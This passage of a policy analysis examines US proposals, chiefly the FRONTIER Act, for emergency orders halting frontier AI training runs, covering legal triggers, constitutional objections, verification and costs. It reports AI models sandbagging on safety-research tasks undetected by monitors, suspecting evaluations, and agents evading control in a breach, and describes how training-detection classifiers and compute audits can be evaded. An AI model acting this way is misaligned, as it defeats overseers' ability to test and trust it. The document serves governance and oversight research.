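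Section 8 also partly answers the objection that a new statute would leave the old powers in place. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this limit by citing a different ground, such as foreign access, as in the June 2026 export-control order. The limit also doesn't bind states. The bill would override new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds much the same subjects at the centre of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state power to halt a run seems to fall outside the duties the bill would override.

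### What other bills would do to a run in progress

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework under which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The framework did not expressly give that body the power to halt a run, but a body that can withdraw a developer's licence could presumably stop one. Defense One (2026) reported that the June 2026 executive order forbids agencies to set up such a licensing system on their own.

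California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with training more directly. It required developers to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before starting to train a model that would use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. This included stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative the developer controlled. But the developer decided when to use it, under conditions in its own safety protocol, and no state official could order a shutdown. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, which might have stopped a run if a judge granted it.

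The bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in emergencies such as a loss of control, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. An order to shut down a model most naturally means stopping its running copies. Such an order would probably cover a reinforcement learning run in which the model acts on real computers, but probably not pretraining.

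*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause all advanced AI development, apparently including runs in progress, until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and it sets no compute threshold. Some people would say that today's models already qualify. This definition is too vague for a proposal that carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

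### Which runs the power covers

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 a second, so the run passes 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Could the Secretary stop the run on day 15, when it has done about 5 × 10^25 operations?

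Read literally, the bill probably doesn't let the government halt a run before it passes 10^26 operations, because the model hasn't yet been trained with that much compute. The government would argue that Congress meant "frontier model" to include the model a run is going to produce, since the bill's definition of a frontier *developer* includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The developer would answer that those words still make sense if they apply only to a run that has passed the threshold but isn't finished. It could add that the bill covers only models "made available or used" in commerce, and that nobody has used a half-trained model for anything. A court could accept either reading.

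This is easy to fix. California's SB 53 covers a developer that has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to cross its threshold. A halt power should use similar words to define the model, without requiring that anyone has already used that much computing power. Developers would then know before starting a run whether the law applied to them.

A harder problem is that a dangerous model may never reach the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Section 8 would not apply to those models, however dangerous they were. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. The FRONTIER Act makes this problem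 worse by letting officials raise the threshold but never lower it, even though better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same ability.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would help for a while. Letting officials designate models based on their capabilities, as the European Commission can under Article 51 of the AI Act, would work for longer, though it would give developers less certainty. That drawback seems too great for routine paperwork, but an emergency power is of little use if it misses most of the leading models. A drafter could keep the compute threshold for reporting duties and let a halt order reach any general-purpose model from a developer that spends, say, over $1 billion a year on AI.

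### What the official must find

The FRONTIER Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Act defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

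This definition requires the risk, but not the harm, to be present or impending. A foreseeable risk that a model will cause a disaster in five years arguably exists now, so the word "imminent" adds very little. A court might read it more strictly, but the drafter shouldn't rely on that. A better trigger would require a substantial likelihood that serious harm will occur before an ordinary, slower procedure could prevent it.

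The Hugging Face breach shows how the trigger might work. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, which is the type of incident the trigger covers. But the damage was nowhere near $1 billion and nobody died, so the Secretary would have had to argue that further training or testing created a foreseeable risk of something far worse. That argument seems reasonable for agents that were learning to break into computers, though it relies on a prediction as well as a record of what happened.

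Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 for assuming that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Requiring a separate finding for each activity the order restricts would partly remedy this. Evidence that a model is dangerous when it has internet access may justify cutting off that access without justifying a stop to pretraining. Section 8 lets the Secretary write an order that narrow, but doesn't require it.

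### What tests of a partly trained model can show

Prediction error during pretraining is only loosely related to whether a model can design a weapon or attack a network. Testers can learn more by copying a checkpoint, training the copy briefly to follow instructions, giving it tools and setting it dangerous tasks. Completing a task is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that an unfinished model lacks it.

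Good test results are even weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An official could not safely assume that the model would behave the same way outside a test, although the finding doesn't prove that suspicion made it behave better. Reading the model's written reasoning may not settle the question, because the institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

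OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it had done worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so a reassuring test result from the start of that stage could be out of date by the end. OpenAI did not measure whether the model would also hide dangerous skills from a regulator, but a regulator would be unwise to rule that out.

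Testers can respond by giving a model the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, or by training a copy on correct answers to see whether its score jumps. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities and found that a few good demonstrations often recovered them. That is encouraging, though a model that hides an ability on its own might be harder to catch.

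The best evidence for a halt order is probably a log of what the model has already done during reinforcement learning, because officials don't have to guess about hidden abilities. Good test results are weak evidence of safety, which matters most when a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order. Section 8 requires the Secretary to lift it once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but passing tests may not establish that. The order should therefore require changes that officials can check, such as isolating the training machines from the internet.

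The bill's rule on evidence gives the department an incentive not to publish testing methods. Officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published before making a formal finding, but if there are none, they need not prepare a technical assessment. A better draft would require the department to publish methods within a fixed time and allow an order without them only in an emergency.

### What drug trials and nuclear plants can teach

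American regulators already stop dangerous work before it is finished. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue orders that take effect immediately. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

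| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | FDA clinical hold | NRC immediately effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Unreasonable and significant risk to people in the trial, or too little information to judge the risk, among other grounds | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a violation was wilful |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed limit; the FDA must answer a complete response within 30 days | No fixed limit |
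| Burden of proof | Secretary must show adequate evidence | In practice the company must satisfy the FDA | NRC staff must show adequate evidence, after the licence holder offers evidence against the order |

The FRONTIER Act and the NRC's rules both use the phrase "adequate evidence." In the NRC's rules, it means roughly enough trustworthy information for a reasonably cautious person to believe the charge. That is close to the probable cause police need for an arrest, and lower than the "more likely than not" standard in most civil cases. That standard is reasonable for a 45-day order but hard to defend for a halt that the Secretary renews for a year. The bill should define the phrase and require stronger proof for renewals.

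The most useful idea to borrow from the FDA is a hold for missing information. If a developer refused to share test results, an official could stop the run without first proving the model was dangerous. But the FDA can do this fairly because a company must file its plans and safety data before a clinical trial begins. Without a similar filing for large training runs, a regulator could keep demanding information and treat any gap as a reason to stop. The analogy also fails because an escaped model endangers people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a clinical trial endangers mainly volunteers.

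The success of NRC reactor shutdowns is only modest evidence that AI halt orders would work. Nuclear plants have licences, on-site inspectors and well-understood ways of failing, and frontier developers have nothing comparable. Shutting down a reactor also removes most of the danger quite quickly, whereas halting a training run leaves the last checkpoint intact.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

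A developer might argue that training a model is speech. The Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. On this view, a halt order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. The government failed to obtain one to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in *New York Times v. United States* (1971).

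The government would reply that it is stopping dangerous conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. This argument is strong if a model is attacking computers during training, but weaker if officials fear what the model will tell people, such as how to make a weapon, because the order then depends on content. Even so, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice and upheld it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is speech, so this objection poses a real legal risk.

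Due process is a more practical problem for the FRONTIER Act. The Constitution usually requires a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that stopped dangerous mining immediately and provided a hearing afterwards. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. A developer under Section 8 might wait 40 days for a decision and could not challenge the evidence in court until a final order came. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court found a horse trainer's suspension unconstitutional because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Section 8 guarantees one, so it might survive a legal challenge, but its chances would be much better if a judge could review a provisional order within about a week.

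The claim that a halt takes private property without compensation looks weak. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told courts to weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. At $4.8 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, a 135-day halt would cost about $650 million, but the developer would keep the checkpoint and the use of the chips. Repeated renewals would strengthen the developer's claim. Congress could still compensate a developer for an order that turns out to be unjustified, which would also make officials more careful.

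The last objection is that Congress would be giving its own power to the Secretary. Congress may delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and only in 1935 has the Supreme Court struck down statutes for lacking one. The Court applied this test leniently again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Section 8 would very likely meet it, because it names the kinds of incident and the scale of harm. An express power is also safer than a broad reading of an old statute, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

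## How to carry out a halt and check that it holds

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the Secretary of Commerce wants to stop a developer's training run on 100,000 chips. Officials would have to find the run, serve the order on somebody who can stop it, specify exactly what must stop, and then check for up to 45 days that it stays stopped. They could do this with existing tools if the developer is a well-known American company that mostly obeys the law. A developer that cheats or a data centre that nobody knows about would be much harder to deal with.

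### Finding the run

The simplest way for a regulator to learn about a run is to make the developer report it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures supplied by companies, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay under a reporting threshold by fine-tuning or enlarging an existing model, or by training a small model on a larger one's outputs.

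Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. A customer who rents 100,000 chips for weeks would be hard to miss. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and no provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere.

Officials could also track the chips, since a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's separate search for large data centres located only 15% of the chips. Software could help locate more by timing how quickly a chip answers a coded message, which limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari expects this to be feasible soon.

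Electricity use and heat can reveal undeclared sites. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with no distinctive features outside. Power use also doesn't show whether a site is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation.

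At the speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second), a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, but only 29 days to reach 10^25. Satellites and power records are therefore decent protection against the largest secret runs but poor protection against runs a tenth that size. The run in this example would draw about 100 megawatts, so it would be difficult to hide. With the leading American labs, officials will usually know where the building is but need to learn what is running inside it, and company reports and cloud records are more useful for that than satellites.

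### Whom to order

A halt order should be directed mainly at the developer, because its staff know which jobs belong to the run and where the checkpoints are. They can save a final checkpoint and stop the run within hours without disturbing anything else.

If the developer refuses to stop, a cloud provider can suspend its account. Providers already do this routinely when customers break their rules, but it doesn't stop training on chips the developer owns. The data-centre operator can cut the power, which is the surest method but also the crudest, since it may shut down hospitals' and banks' systems in the same building. The Secretary could order the developer to stop and send copies of the order to the cloud provider and the operator, with instructions to act only if the developer misses the deadline. Either company would then find it hard to claim later that it didn't know it was helping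 to break an order.

### What "stopped" means

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the ability to restrict training, post-training and inference (running a trained model). An order that only said "stop training" would invite an argument about the other two. A 45-day order could use these defaults:

| Activity | Default | Reason |
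|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Save a checkpoint, then stop | The developer loses almost no work |
| Post-training on the run's checkpoints | Stop | It can add dangerous skills quickly |
| The checkpoints | Keep them in locked storage and log all access | Officials may need to test them |
| Internal use of the checkpoints | Stop, if the Secretary has found that this use is dangerous too | An unfinished model can already do harm inside a company |
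| Smaller experiments | Allow up to a total computing limit, without the run's checkpoints | Researchers can keep working but can't rebuild the model |
| Older models already on sale | Allow | The finding of danger doesn't cover them |

Ordering the developer to delete the checkpoints would be a mistake. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that it may be impossible to prove that every copy of a model is gone, and that the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on one portable drive. Deletion would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken order much more expensive. The developer should instead file a cryptographic hash of the last checkpoint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The developer then couldn't pass off a further-trained model as the old one, although it could still train a hidden copy.

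The limit on smaller experiments needs to be a specific number. MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training to 10^23 operations, a tenth of its cap on training runs. A thousand chips would reach 10^23 in about three days. The same limit seems a reasonable starting point for an emergency order, if it applies to all the developer's experiments combined. Otherwise the developer could split one large job into fifty small ones.

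### Checking that the run stays stopped

Inspection is the most dependable method available now. An inspector can count the chips, read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to them, and compare both with the electricity bill. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspection and continuous monitoring of data centres as technically ready, and give their lowest rating to controls built into chips and to monitoring by software. All three work at MIRI, which wants a much broader halt than this one, so they are fairly credible when they admit that much of the technology is immature.

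Inspectors need access to a company's systems as well as a right to enter. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it planned to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check a halt far better than an official with a warrant who had never seen the systems.

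If the chips are allowed to do other work, somebody has to check that this work isn't training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier for this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and does not inspect the code or the data. Training leaves a physical trace because, after each prediction, the chip works backwards through the model to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computing as the prediction.

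Across 1,404 runs, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds trying to evade it, using methods such as mixing training with ordinary use or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, so in the worst case it missed more than half. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a cluster of 100,000. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless runs. If that rate held chip by chip, a developer that fully complied with a halt would still have about 3,000 of its 100,000 chips flagged at any moment. A flag is therefore enough to justify an inspection, but not a $10 million fine.

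The more serious weakness is that a developer who owns the chips could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need tamper-proof hardware. Some researchers are trying to avoid that requirement by measuring from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws to check whether the chip is doing what its owner declared. This is laboratory work and is some way from a product that an agency could buy.

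Network monitoring is also at the proposal stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These records might help show whether a developer had sent a checkpoint elsewhere or joined several sites into one run, and using them wouldn't require trusting the chips.

On-chip controls would be the most powerful option if they existed. In one design, small circuits across the chip disable it unless a regulator keeps renewing a coded licence. In another, a tamper-proof processor counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Anyone drafting a halt power today should assume these controls won't be available.

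A cheaper approach is to audit the company's records of its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to log every job by type and chip-hours, and argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In 45 days, 100,000 chips supply 108 million chip-hours. If a developer hid 6% of those, it could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Auditors could therefore confirm that a huge run had stopped, but they couldn't rule out substantial secret post-training.

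### How a halt can fail

The chips that train a model can also serve it to customers, and an operator can quickly switch them back to training. Reinforcement learning makes a halt even harder to verify, because much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts, which looks like serving customers. Officials can classify the workloads or, if they don't trust the results, order the chips switched off. Switching them off is very reliable but makes the halt far more expensive.

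A developer might also spread the run over many sites or move it abroad. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these is about a fortieth the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so they don't show that a frontier run could work this way. Moving a checkpoint is much easier, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The best response is the rule in Section 8 that the order binds the company's affiliates, so continuing the run at a foreign subsidiary would violate it. This should work against a developer with American executives and assets. To stop a secret group, governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies, or on limiting the size and memory of clusters that nobody monitors.

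Better algorithms weaken a long halt more than a short one. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over 45 days, that is a reduction of roughly 13% to 40%. A run that needed 100,000 chips would still need at least 60,000 to finish in the same time, which is no easier to hide. After three years, even the lowest estimate gives a 27-fold reduction, and a rule based on large clusters starts to fail. Barnett proposes lowering the threshold over time and restricting some AI research. Restricting research might be necessary to sustain a moratorium for years, but it would be excessive for a 45-day order.

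People who want international limits already worry about the same trend. After Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, backslashN (2026) asked in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whether unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more. That is a fair point, but it only means the problem would arrive later.

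More of the improvement in AI also comes after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these changes caused it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that laws built around pretraining would become less effective, and proposed more transparency and monitoring of other inputs, including the computing used to run models. Kaplan raises a related objection to using prediction error in pretraining as a speed limit, which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A halt order can address this by expressly stopping post-training, as in the table above.

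### A halt in one country and a halt in two

An American order against one company doesn't stop America's other developers, so the country's lead over China might shrink very little. If the government halted all of them, the lead would depend on how fast China could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this catch-up for a period when AI systems do much of their own engineering. In its main example, China starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because China gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

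On those numbers, the US could halt for 45 days and keep its lead. But if China had as much computing power as the US, it would catch up in 4.4 months, about as long as a provisional order followed by one 90-day final order. Gan took the main assumptions from a scenario and doesn't present them as estimates of either country's real position. The model is more useful for showing that the result depends on how long the halt lasts, how much computing power the rival has, and how well American labs protect their research.

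If both countries stopped, neither would lose ground to the other, but each would have to check that the other wasn't cheating. Checking would get harder over time because both would keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement could surpass existing models more quickly, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the two countries would never agree to stop. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they support funding verification research before negotiations begin.

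Actual diplomacy is much less ambitious. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel might let Washington tell Beijing why it had halted a run and ask for a matching step, but it wouldn't let either side check that the other had halted.

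A halt agreed between two countries would need inspectors in both and some way of dealing with military data centres, which neither army will be keen to open. A domestic halt order needs neither, so it is much more practical in the near future, as long as it is short.

### What a mistaken order would cost

If 100,000 chips sit idle for 45 days, the developer loses 100,000 × 24 × 45 = 108 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that costs $216 million.

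Two dollars an hour is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100 at $2.74 in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements in mid-October, which would raise the cost of the halt to about $296 million or $381 million. The H100's price had risen by 22% in a month. Newer chips cost even more. Jeong (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reported a price of $6.75 for Nvidia's B200 in September, or about $729 million for the same halt.

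A halt would cost less if the developer used the chips for other work. High rental prices reflect demand for the chips, so the developer could use them to serve more customers or rent them out. If it recovered 80% of the chips' value, the loss at $2.74 would fall to about $59 million. But officials can allow this only if they can tell serving from training, so better verification would make a mistaken order cheaper and a justified one easier to enforce.

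The cost would be higher if the halt let a rival launch first. If the new model would have brought in an extra $5 billion a year, a 45-day delay would cost about $620 million in sales, though the developer might recover some of that later. The developer would lose more if customers signed long contracts with the rival.

An official could compare these figures with the harm the order might prevent. A halt that costs $296 million makes financial sense only if it cuts the chance of $1 billion in damage (the FRONTIER Act's minimum) by at least about 30 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.3 points would be enough. Uncertainty about the size and likelihood of the disaster therefore matters far more than the price of chips.
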